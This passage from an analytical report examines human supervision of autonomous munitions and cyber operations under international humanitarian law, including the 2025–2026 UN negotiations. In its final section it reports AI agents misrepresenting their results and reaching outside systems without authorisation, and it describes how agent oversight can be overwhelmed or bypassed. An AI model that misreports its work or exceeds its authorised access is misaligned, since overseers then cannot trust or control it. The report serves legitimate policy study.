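The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for an accident, despite having had only limited control over what happened, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which people had to take over from complicated automated systems in an emergency.

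An operator who had a clear picture of the bus, 20 seconds to act and a working link, but was looking at a phone, is still at fault. But if the bus appeared 3 seconds before impact, or the operator was checking eleven other munitions, whoever set up the mission that way is mainly responsible. An armed force could make this easier to judge by recording what was on the operator's screen, for how long, and whether the link worked.

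Dobos and colleagues describe the opposite worry, that operators who can blame a machine may feel less responsible and take less care. Both problems can occur in the same unit, because operators may feel shielded by the software before an accident and discover afterwards that their superiors hold them responsible. Telling operators beforehand which errors they can realistically stop would help with both.

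### Training and screens

Training is the obvious remedy. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) recommends practical guidance to keep people assessing a system's output critically. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* suggests simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally, and procedures that encourage critical use. It says the Israeli military already does this. The West Point results give some support to training, but general lessons about AI are probably not enough. Operators need practice with the particular system they will supervise, including its mistakes.

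Practice could also prepare operators for long quiet shifts. If a weapon makes a mistake once in a thousand attacks, an operator may never have seen one before having to stop one. Trainers could insert simulated errors into exercises at a much higher rate and measure how many each operator caught and how quickly. The results would replace the invented 0.7 with a measured catch rate, although stress would probably lower that rate in combat.

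Better on-screen explanations are a less certain remedy. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The radar hunter's operator would probably benefit more from the raw picture of the target than from a sentence about why the classifier chose it, because the operator can check the picture independently.

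Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Their results give reason for caution about making people think first. Participants took as much time as they liked and committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, yet most of those it contradicted still changed their minds. Thinking first is likely to work better if the operator also has another source of information, such as a second sensor or a map of civilian sites.

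Some of the most useful changes are to procedures and munitions rather than to operators' psychology. An armed force can limit the number of simultaneous attacks to what its operators can check. It can program munitions to circle once more before diving, to give the operator more time, and to break off the attack if the link to the operator fails. It can also let the operator abort without asking anyone. These measures somewhat reduce military effectiveness, and a ship under missile attack can use few of them. Its crew, like C-RAM's, exercises most of its control by choosing when to switch on the automatic mode.

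## Whether the law requires that someone can stop the weapon

Giving operators time, a working link and an abort button costs an armed force money and some military effectiveness, so it matters whether the force may lawfully do without them. The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the source of the duties to verify targets and to choose weapons with care. Two more of its duties bear on the question, and their wording matters:

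- In all military operations, the parties must take "constant care" to spare civilians.

- If it "becomes apparent" that the target is protected or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive, the attack "shall be cancelled or suspended".

The article does not mention a supervisor or a data link. The treaty expressly assigns the duty to verify to those who plan or decide on the attack, but does not specify who must cancel it.

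### Two readings of "becomes apparent"

Suppose version B, the radar hunter with a frozen image classifier, has been circling for an hour when a school bus parks beside the radar it is about to attack. An operator who sees the bus must abort if the expected harm is now excessive. But if the armed force launched the munition without a data link, nobody sees the bus and the strike kills the children.

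On a narrow reading, nobody has broken the duty to cancel, because it binds only people who know, and the presence of the bus never became apparent to anyone. The wording supports this reading, since the protocol's drafters could have required attackers to keep watching the target until impact and did not. Several states also declared, when they joined the protocol, that commanders should be judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

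On a wide reading, "constant care" obliges attackers to keep, as far as feasible, the means to notice such a change and act on it. Otherwise an armed force could escape the duty to cancel by removing the camera. The declarations do not fully answer this objection, because information that an ordinary camera would have supplied was arguably available to the force that chose to fly without one. However, "constant care" is so general that a lawyer could derive almost any precaution from it, which weakens the wide reading.

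A less ambitious argument, based on the choice of weapons, leads to much the same result. If a force has two munitions that differ only in that one has a link, and the link can be expected to save civilians, the force neglects a feasible precaution by using the one without it. The breach occurs at launch, regardless of what becomes apparent later. This argument seems stronger than the wide reading, but it applies only if the force already has a munition with a link, and Article 57 does not clearly oblige it to buy one.

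The duty is harder to apply when software monitors itself. Suppose version C, which retrains its classifier in flight, detects that a picture of a civilian lorry now scores above its permitted limit. The law applies to people, so on the narrow reading a warning that stays inside the munition makes nothing apparent to anyone. On the wide reading, the force should have programmed the munition to break off the attack automatically. The treaty allows for this because it requires that the attack stop, but not that a person stop it. However, no sensor can measure whether harm is excessive, so an automatic abort could not fulfil the whole duty.

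### A shell in flight and a munition that waits

Whether a precaution is feasible depends on military and humanitarian circumstances, so it may be possible with one weapon but not another.

An artillery shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away is in the air for about a minute. Nobody can recall it, but few lawyers think this makes artillery unlawful. Defenders of the narrow reading could also cite cruise missiles, since armed forces have long used models that nobody can redirect after launch. At 800 kilometres an hour, a cruise missile takes 75 minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres.

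Flight time makes a great difference, however. Suppose that civilians come to stay near a target at an average rate, *λ*, of once every ten hours. The chance that this has happened within *t* hours of launch is

1 − e^(−*λt*)

This is 0.17 per cent for the shell and 12 per cent for the cruise missile, but 59 per cent for a munition that strikes after nine hours. An abort button would matter on most of the munition's flights but hardly ever for the shell, which would also leave almost no time to press it. The munition's users may thus have to take a precaution that nobody would demand of a gunner. A pilot who guides a bomb with a laser can already steer it into open ground in the last seconds, so there is no general reason to think that the duty to cancel ends when the weapon leaves the aircraft.

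Learning in operation gives the launch assessment a second way to go out of date. If version C's classifier drifts far enough to matter at an average rate *μ*, and the drift is independent of where civilians go, the formula becomes

1 − e^(−(*λ* + *μ*)*t*)

If *μ* is also once every ten hours, the figure after nine hours rises from 59 to 83 per cent. Article 57 does not distinguish between kinds of software, but the case for keeping a way to intervene is stronger when the software can change.

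A commander could also reasonably conclude that live supervision is not practically possible, and therefore not required, because a radio link may reveal where the launch crew is or the enemy may jam it. But the commander can still take the precaution of shortening the flight. If the munition has only twenty minutes to find its target, the figures fall to 3 per cent for version B and 6 per cent for version C. A commander who cannot supervise a munition may therefore have to limit it more tightly, and if no feasible limit brings the expected harm down to a proportionate level, the attack is unlawful.

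### When an attack begins

The duty to cancel applies only when there is an attack to cancel. Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify when an attack starts. This rarely matters with a rifle, because the bullet arrives about a second after the soldier pulls the trigger. With version B, the attack could start at launch, as the ICRC argues, or hours later, when the munition commits to a target.

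If the attack begins at launch, the duty to cancel it applies for the whole flight. A commander who learns after five hours that a ceasefire has started, or that refugees are entering the search area, must stop the munition if possible. If the munition has no link, nobody can cancel the attack at any point in a nine-hour flight, so the wide reading is much more demanding on this view.

If the attack begins when the munition commits to a target, the time for cancelling it shrinks to the dive, perhaps 30 seconds. It also becomes unclear who must verify the target. That duty falls on those who "plan or decide upon" the attack, and in an unsupervised flight no person decides anything at that moment. Either the commander who launched the munition counts as having planned the attack, and so had to make the same checks before launch, or nobody has the duty, which cannot be right. The later starting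 point makes sense only if a supervisor is there to verify the target. Until the munition commits to a target, "constant care" still applies, since it covers military operations in general and not only attacks.

The number of attacks in one launch also matters, because the test of proportionality applies to each attack. Suppose a reusable drone strikes ten radars in one flight, nine of them in empty fields and the tenth, a minor one, beside a house with eight people in it. The ten strikes might be proportionate if they count as a single attack, but the tenth probably isn't if it counts separately. The ICRC avoids this problem by requiring that each possible strike be lawful. This seems the better approach, because a commander could otherwise justify almost any strike by launching it together with enough harmless ones.

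### What commanders answer for

Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol require commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their command. Commanders can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have alerted them and did not do what was feasible to stop it. These rules would cover a commander who knew that a crew was ignoring its abort procedure. A munition is not a subordinate in this sense, so commanders' responsibility for it rests on their own decisions, above all the decision to launch.

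Criminal guilt is harder to prove than a breach of Article 57. Prosecutors must usually show that the accused meant to attack civilians or knew that the harm would be clearly excessive, although some courts have accepted recklessness. A supervisor who saw the school bus, had time to abort and did nothing could well meet that test. A commander who launched the munition without a link probably would not, though the state could still be responsible and owe compensation. This difference, together with the narrow reading, gives commanders an incentive to choose weapons that send no data back.

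### Why ask for a new rule?

The ICRC wants a new treaty to require effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation. This suggests that existing law does not already require them, since a new rule would otherwise be unnecessary.

The ICRC's proposals do not by themselves show that the law already requires someone to be able to stop the weapon, because they are meant partly to spell out limits that states can derive from existing rules and partly to strengthen those rules. The ICRC also reports that armed forces supervise their close-in guns and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming missiles, which lets the user "cancel or suspend an attack when necessary". This practice is good evidence that supervision is often feasible, at least for defences close to their crews, but weaker evidence that states consider themselves legally bound to supervise. They also have self-interested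 reasons to do so, such as not shooting down their own aircraft.

States that wanted weapons to switch themselves off have written express rules. A Hague convention of 1907 requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Under the 1996 rules on landmines, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Supporters of the narrow reading can argue that these rules would have been pointless if a general duty already existed. But the rules also set figures that an engineer can test, which a general duty cannot do.

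So the ICRC's request shows that the existing duty is disputed and imprecise, and not that there is none.

### The December 2025 draft

States have tried to settle part of this question in the Group of Governmental Experts. Its working draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (the abbreviation stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), contained a list of measures for keeping weapons under human judgement and control. Two of them bear directly on stopping a weapon and on learning:

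- States should ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".
- They should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

The clause on deactivation would have required less than it seems to, because its "and/or" meant that a munition nobody can contact would comply if a timer disarmed it after nine hours. The timer would protect people who come across the munition after the mission, but not the people on the bus that parks beside the radar in the third hour.

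The clause on mission parameters singled out learning in operation but would not have banned it. Version C could have proposed an update by radio and waited for a person to accept it, perhaps after comparing how the old and new classifiers scored a set of civilian pictures. The person would be approving what the weapon had learned instead of approving attacks. This might suit an operator who has minutes to decide while the munition circles but only seconds once it dives.

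Read literally, however, the clause might not have covered version C's most dangerous fault. People set the type of target to "radars", and that setting stays the same when the classifier drifts until it mistakes lorries for radars. The area, duration and number of attacks also stay the same. To cover the drift, the clause would have to apply to how the system recognises targets as well as to the parameters people enter.

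Another weakness is the word "significantly". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that it concerned some of the observers at an online consultation on 28 January 2026, a group that included non-party states, international organisations and campaigners. The objection is strong for weapons that learn in small steps. If each update raises a lorry's score by 0.02, no single update looks significant, but ten of them raise it by 0.20. The word also leaves open who decides what is significant, and in flight only the software making the change may be able to decide. Without the word, however, an autopilot that learned to save fuel and so extended a flight by a few seconds would have needed permission. A clause with a measurable limit on the total change since launch would avoid both problems.

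Some observers also wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations rather than recommendations. Both measures above had the same defect, because states only "should" adopt them.

### What the experts adopted in September

Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March the United States would not accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this too weak. Good faith describes a person's state of mind, and a commander can act in good faith without any means of stopping the weapon.

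In August the ICRC (2026) urged the group to adopt all the elements in the draft report, add others, and use them as the basis for negotiating a binding treaty in 2027, but the draft became shorter. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the chair explaining a revised version on 3 September. He had removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. He said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

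Any clause on stopping a weapon raises the same dilemma. If the wide reading of Article 57 is right, a recommendation that states "should" make weapons stoppable is weaker than the law that already binds them, and a government could later cite it as evidence that the matter is optional. The chair also replaced vague terms such as "substantially" with "material" throughout. Lawyers, who use the word elsewhere, may prefer it, but an engineer still cannot tell from it how much learning is too much.

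UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report adopted on 4 September separately from the revised draft of the day before, and the two should not be confused. At the preparatory meeting the following week, which the United Nations also transcribed automatically, delegations described what had survived:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report, as delegations described it |
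|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" needed | Control and human judgement kept (chair, Italy, United States) |
| Weapons with unforeseeable effects | Use prohibited if effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Prohibition not kept (Brazil, ICRC) |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Limits not kept (France, Norway) |
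| Legal review after modification | Recommended if the change significantly affects targeting or effects | Not kept (France, Ireland) |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Recommended | Not mentioned |

The deletions heavily affect systems that learn in operation. The text no longer includes the clause that named real-time machine learning or the recommendation to review a weapon again after a significant change. Norway said that some measures, including human authorisation of material changes to mission and target parameters, had not matured in time. The phrase "target parameters" would have come closer to covering a drifting classifier than the December wording did. Austria, which had complained of late deletions and last-minute demands from a few delegations, said the result remained "quite below our expectations".

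A group that decides by consensus drops a clause when any member objects strongly enough, and the reasons may differ, so the omission does not show that states agreed to let weapons modify themselves freely. The United States said that the group simply needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. France likewise wanted the experts to continue working on both subjects. It is unclear from the delegations' statements whether timely deactivation survived in some form, so neither side of the argument can safely rely on it.

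### Turkey's reading

A few hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. She said they should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Turkey also understood one paragraph of the draft as permitting autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, which suggests that some language on mission parameters was still in the text that afternoon.

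Turkey's position is a plausible reading of the word "control". Italy's delegate later said that, under the report, people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", and limits set before launch are a natural example of indirect control. But few people have asked for constant direct control. An operator who watches version B and presses a button only when something goes wrong does not exercise such control, and neither does a crew that can call a munition back twice in nine hours. Turkey therefore rejected an extreme demand without addressing the narrower question of whether someone must be able to intervene at all.

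Turkey also pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It said that "must" in the report reflects only the obligations each state already has, and that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the text as customary law. Other states are not bound by this interpretation, but it shows that a consensus text settles little when each government can interpret it differently.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

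The September report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that early on 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing itself to make it binding. The conference's president said that some delegations had objected to the verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

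About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The opponents got much of what they had asked for in September. Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, had wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States had asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and perhaps subgroups on legal and technical issues. Israel had stressed that the experts' report did not prejudge the nature of the elements it contained.

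Anews reports that the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution from the previous month, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open.

The group now has time to restore the clauses it lost. The technical subgroups proposed by the United States would be a sensible place to work out how much a weapon may change before a person has to approve it. But any of the convention's 128 parties can still block the result. Until states agree on something more precise, whether version C needs a working abort link will depend on how each government reads Article 57. For those that have not joined the protocol, such as Turkey and the United States, it will depend on how they read the customary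 duty of precaution.

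## Whether people can supervise autonomous cyber operations

Article 57 also applies to attacks that consist only of code, such as a program that disables an enemy headquarters' computers. The person supervising such a program sees addresses, commands and replies from other machines, perhaps several a second, but cannot see any harm it causes. Lawyers also disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks, and the answer affects what a supervisor has to do.

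### When the law applies

IHL applies to a cyber operation only if it is linked to an armed conflict. A gang that robs a bank by computer in a country at war commits a crime, but it doesn't breach IHL unless the robbery is connected to the fighting. The ICRC notes in *International humanitarian law and cyber operations during armed conflicts* (2019) that outsiders may be unable to establish this link if they can't identify who carried out the operation. The people running the operation know who they are, so this difficulty doesn't excuse them. *Twenty years on* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020) mentions that the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia disclosed their wartime cyber operations against the Islamic State group.

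Most of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply only to "attacks", meaning acts of violence. The best-known attempt to apply this term to cyber operations is the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding text that legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre and revised in 2017. The manual treats a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts counted a loss of function as damage if restoring it would require replacing physical parts. The ICRC goes further and treats any operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack.

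Suppose three programs each stop a railway's trains by disabling its signals. The first burns out the motors that move the points, the second ruins the controllers so that engineers have to replace them, and the third wipes software that engineers can reload in two days. The first is an attack under every view, the second is an attack according to most of the Tallinn experts, and the third is an attack only under the ICRC's view.

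Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, found 24 states that had mentioned the question of which cyber operations count as attacks. Six take a narrow view based on physical harm, 12 take a broader one, and six leave the question open. Israel, for example, would count cutting the power to a military airfield as an attack if this is expected to make an aircraft crash, while Costa Rica thinks that encrypting someone's data could be enough. Sources also interpret New Zealand's statement differently. NATO CCDCOE's page *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists New Zealand among the states that count a loss of function without physical damage as an attack, whereas Biggio and Kastelic think New Zealand means only permanent and irreversible loss.

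A related dispute is whether data is an "object". Only 11 states have addressed the question, according to Biggio and Kastelic. Seven say yes, two say no on the grounds that an object must be visible and tangible, and two want further study. The ICRC argues for protecting essential civilian data because replacing paper files with digital ones should not leave people less protected.

Biggio and Kastelic imagine a wiper, a program that destroys data, aimed at the power supply of two data centres, one military and one holding social security records. If the planners expect it to cause fires, it is an attack on any view. If they expect it only to delete data, the rules on proportionality do not apply on the narrow view, but the duty of constant care and the special protection of hospitals and similar services still do. An operator who sees the wiper reach the social security records is therefore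 under the duty to cancel or suspend on the broad view, but only under the vaguer duty of constant care on the narrow one.

The broad view can also favour cyber operations. If deleting a military database would give the same advantage as bombing the building, with less danger to civilians, the attacker may have to choose deletion. A complete ban on autonomous cyber operations could therefore lead armed forces to use explosives instead in some cases.

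Autonomy makes the threshold harder to apply in advance, because a program told to disable a server might do so by deleting files or by overheating the hardware. Its users would have to judge the operation by the most harmful method available to it.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a book from the NATO centre, Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) explain that someone had to help the worm into the plant's computers, but it then manipulated data without real-time instructions from its makers. They think it was arguably the first highly autonomous weapon. No government has acknowledged responsibility for it, and IHL may not have applied because Iran was not openly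 at war with the states that observers suspect.

Stuxnet's rules were fixed and very specific. Before interfering with machinery, it checked for a particular type of industrial controller connected to particular motors running within a certain range of speeds. This check prevented such damage on other computers but did not stop Stuxnet from spreading to them. It was programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012, but the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The spread still mattered because owners had to clean their machines and strangers could study the code. The ICRC warns that others can repurpose a cyber tool once someone has used it.

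NotPetya had no comparable check. In June 2017 its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it then copied itself across company networks and scrambled the computers it reached. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their data back. The United States and the United Kingdom blamed the Russian military, which was already involved in fighting in eastern Ukraine. The worm also hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and hospitals in Pennsylvania, and a White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya followed the same fixed instructions everywhere it spread and did not learn from the systems it infected.

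Some arithmetic from the study of epidemics shows why fixed code can have such unpredictable results. Let *R* be the average number of further computers that each infected computer infects. If *R* is below 1, one infection leads on average to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

infected computers, including the first. That is two if *R* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the spread may continue until it runs out of vulnerable machines. Engineers write the copying rule, but *R* also depends on how many vulnerable machines each computer can reach, which is very different in an isolated plant and in a shipping company with offices in a hundred countries. They could know every line of the code and still be wrong about *R*.

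Supervising NotPetya after its release would hardly have helped. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that it brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. Researchers found no remote off switch, so its makers must have exercised any control they had before they released it.

### Limits that can stand in for an operator

The ICRC describes three technical limits in *The Principle of Distinction*, a legal briefing from 2023. System-fencing stops a program from running unless it finds an exact match with the target system. Geo-fencing confines it to a range of internet addresses. A kill switch disables it after a set time or on a remote command.

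System-fencing can replace an operator's check of a machine's identity, and probably improves on it, because software compares configurations more reliably than people do. But a controller that matches the expected configuration may not be a lawful target. The same model of controller might be used in both an arms factory and a waterworks, so the software has to check for a feature found only at the factory, and a person has to identify that feature.

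Geo-fencing is weaker because internet addresses correspond more closely to companies and service providers than to borders. A ministry's address may belong to a commercial data centre that also serves a clinic. Addresses are also reassigned, so someone should recheck the list of addresses shortly before launch.

A timer can stop a program even when nobody can contact it, but the timer has to be short. Stuxnet's built-in stop date fell about two years after its discovery. A remote switch can stop a program sooner, but only on copies that can receive the signal. In May 2017 the researcher Marcus Hutchins halted much of the WannaCry outbreak by registering a web address that the worm tried to contact, but copies that could not reach the address kept running.

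None of these limits caps the number of copies, and uncontrolled copying is what went wrong with NotPetya. The ICRC points out that designers have to build self-propagation into a program. The simplest limit on spread is therefore to leave it out, or to let the program move only between machines on an approved list. As an example of an indiscriminate means of attack, the ICRC's briefing describes malware that exploits a flaw common to civilian and military systems, copies itself and starts out on an open network. NotPetya fits that description closely, whether or not it counts as "autonomous".

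### Defending one's own network

If malware can take over a bank's network in 45 seconds, a defence that waits for human approval will usually be too late. Defensive software therefore acts first. It might disconnect any computer that starts rewriting hundreds of files a minute, and a technician can reconnect the computer if the alarm was false.

This trade-off is worthwhile when mistakes do little harm. Suppose an office with 5,000 computers has 50 false alarms a month, and each takes ten minutes of somebody's time. That is a little over eight hours of lost work a month. An outbreak that disabled every machine for five days would waste 25,000 working days. People still need to review the alarms, but they can do it the next morning.

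Automatic disconnection is harder to justify if the computer runs a drug pump or a power station's controls, because a sudden disconnection could hurt someone. Those machines should be on a list that the software may not disconnect without a person's approval. Defensive software can also fail on many computers at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed what Microsoft estimated to be 8.5 million computers, including some in hospitals, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. No attacker was involved, and the fault did not come from anything the software had learned. Sending the update to a few thousand machines first would have revealed the fault.

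Learning in operation is much more common in cyber systems than in weapons. Some intrusion detectors keep updating their statistical model of normal traffic, because otherwise every new employee or program would set off alarms. But a detector that does this can come to treat an intruder's traffic as normal. For example, if a detector flags any week with more than twice the previous week's traffic, an intruder who raises the traffic by 10 per cent a week never triggers it, yet after a year the traffic is about 140 times its original level. A second, fixed limit that the software cannot raise by itself would catch this, much as a frozen launch copy would restrain version C.

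Automatic action is harder to justify once a defensive program acts outside its own network. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a program that disables the apparent source of an intrusion might disable a computer that a clinic depends on. The clinic would have no technician standing by to reverse the mistake, and its staff might not know what had happened.

### Dependencies that nobody can see

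The ICRC's 2019 paper gives the example of an operation against an electricity network that cuts power to a hospital and kills patients in intensive care. It counts such deaths as harm from the attack if they were foreseeable. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that cyber operations in recent conflicts have left hundreds of thousands of people without power and disrupted water supplies, banking and transport. Attackers must assess all reasonably foreseeable effects, direct and indirect. Zhou's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) adds that effects can cascade across sectors and borders.

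Finding all the dependencies is difficult even for careful planners. Suppose 40 civilian services rely on a data centre and the planners have a 95 per cent chance of discovering each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that they find all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. They will probably miss one or two, and those may be important. A network scan shows which machines exchange messages, but it doesn't show that one short daily message orders a hospital's blood supplies.

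The ICRC thinks operators who enter a system themselves can respect the principle of distinction because they will normally know where they are and what they are doing. That is true of the machine they have entered, but less so of the services connected to it. Human operators can also take time to gather outside knowledge, for example by asking an engineer who has worked on similar networks or waiting a week for better intelligence. The supervisor of a diving munition cannot do this.

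Choosing a reversible effect also helps. Encrypting a database and keeping the key does less lasting harm than deleting the database. But reversing the command does not undo all its consequences. If an operation cuts power for an hour, a patient may die before it is restored. A reversible effect can also still fall under the rules on attacks. One national position quoted by Biggio and Kastelic covers systems that stop providing their service "whether temporarily or permanently, reversibly or not".

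### Agents that plan as they go

Newer cyber tools use AI agents, in which a language model receives a goal, issues a command and uses the result to choose the next one. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in this way to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. According to the company, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. These included whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take.

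This was espionage, so it indicates little about how such agents would behave in an attack under IHL. The account is also Anthropic's own, and outsiders have had little way to check the percentages. But it gives a realistic idea of how few decisions people may need to make. Anthropic reported thousands of requests at the peak, often several a second. Two a second is 7,200 an hour, and a supervisor who spent five seconds on each would need ten hours to read them.

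Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as secret. A person who relies on an agent's own summary to approve its next step may therefore approve an operation against a system that the agent has misdescribed.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how far agents can get on simulated networks. One exercise is a 32-step attack on a mock company network. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, with a larger budget. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The network also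 had no active defenders. A bigger limitation for assessing oversight is that the exercise measured whether agents reached their goal, so an agent could score well even if it was bad at sparing bystanders.

People often call these agents adaptive, but neither account describes a change to a model's parameters during a task. The agents planned anew as results came in. If *H*ₜ is everything the agent has read and done up to step *t*, its next action is

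*f*(*H*ₜ, *θ*)

so its behaviour can change at every step even though *θ* stays fixed. That is enough to defeat foresight, with or without learning. An agent that chooses among ten commands at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Which one it follows depends on what it finds in the enemy's network, which nobody has seen in full. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside systems without authorisation.

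Freezing the parameters still helps because engineers can then use a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if the parameter file does, to confirm that the agent they are about to use has the parameters the reviewers approved. But many agents also keep written notes between sessions. A mistaken note, such as "all machines in this range are military", can change the agent's later behaviour without changing the checksum. Reviewers should therefore check the notes too, or delete them.

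### Approval by stage, supervision and preset limits

The campaign Anthropic described suggests that it is practical for people to authorise each stage of an operation rather than every command. The stages might be exploring a network, entering it, moving to other machines and finally causing the intended effect.

These approvals would add little time to most attacks. If an operation takes three weeks and each of four approvals takes half an hour, the delays add up to two hours, or about 0.4 per cent of the total. A ship's crew facing a missile would not have time for them, but intruders often spend weeks inside a network anyway. Some attacks are more urgent, such as those that rely on a flaw the enemy is about to repair. A commander could prepare for these by getting approval in advance, with a short expiry time.

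The last approval matters most because the final stage may be irreversible and people know most about the target by then. Exploring a network can break something by accident, but it is usually not an attack. A person who approves the final effect plainly "decides upon" the attack and has the duty to verify the target. The request should list the machines, the commands and the expected consequences for civilians. The approver should also see evidence from a source other than the agent's summary, since automation bias is as likely here as at a targeting screen. The approval should lapse if the target changes. If the agent learns in operation, the approval should also lapse when its parameters change, or engineers should freeze them before the last stage.

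Supervision is less useful when the agent acts several times a second. A supervisor can instead watch for a few important events, such as a move to a new machine or an attempt to delete files, and the software can pause the agent at each one until the supervisor approves. Stopping an agent can also be dangerous. A munition that breaks off its attack usually leaves things as they were, but an agent that stops halfway through changing an electricity substation's settings may leave it in a state that nobody intended. Designers need to decide beforehand how the agent can stop safely, and test it. If the agent is a worm, the supervisor may be unable to reach its copies to stop them.

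Preset limits are the only arrangement that is always fast enough. They are enforced while the program runs and can cover addresses, commands and duration. Their legal value depends on the work people did beforehand. If a list contains 60 machines that the program may disable, somebody must have judged that disabling any of them, or all of them together, would be lawful. If the list is a day old and one server has since started handling ambulance calls, the limit will permit an attack that a person with current information would have cancelled.

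Automatic action within preset limits is reasonable for defending one's own network, where delay is harmful and most errors can be reversed. When an operation affects other people's systems, a person should normally approve the final stage, and there should be limits on targets, spread and duration. Fixed code needs these precautions as well as agents do. NotPetya, for example, was fixed code and should have had both approval and limits. If "attack" is read narrowly, the law may not require these precautions for an operation that only deletes civilian data, but the duty of constant care is still a good reason to take them.

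### What governments have said about human control

Governments have published much less about human control of cyber operations than about control of weapons. Liivoja and Väljataga found that the two discussions had developed separately. The Group of Governmental Experts had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, and the drafters of the US directive on autonomous weapons deliberately left out cyber capabilities, partly for lack of time. The 2023 version of the directive also excludes them. At UN talks on cyber security in 2019, participants noted that autonomous features could make cyber technologies less predictable, but did not treat this as raising new legal questions.

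By the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, and 32 of these dealt with IHL. Biggio and Kastelic's survey includes positions that Colombia and Slovenia issued in 2025, both of which refer to loss of functionality. The survey reports no state that requires a person to approve or supervise a cyber operation, though it concentrates on "attack" and data. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a 2024 paper, reports that Australia is investing in autonomous cyber capabilities that use AI.

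The ICRC has been more cautious here than with weapons. In July 2026 it asked states to consider whether existing law provides enough protection against "increasingly autonomous" cyber capabilities or whether these capabilities need additional limits. It did not propose a ban or compulsory supervision. In April 2026 the ICRC, Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland had published a draft text on upholding IHL in cyber operations. Zhou describes the discussions that led to it as focused on current problems, with growing autonomy as a matter for continued dialogue.

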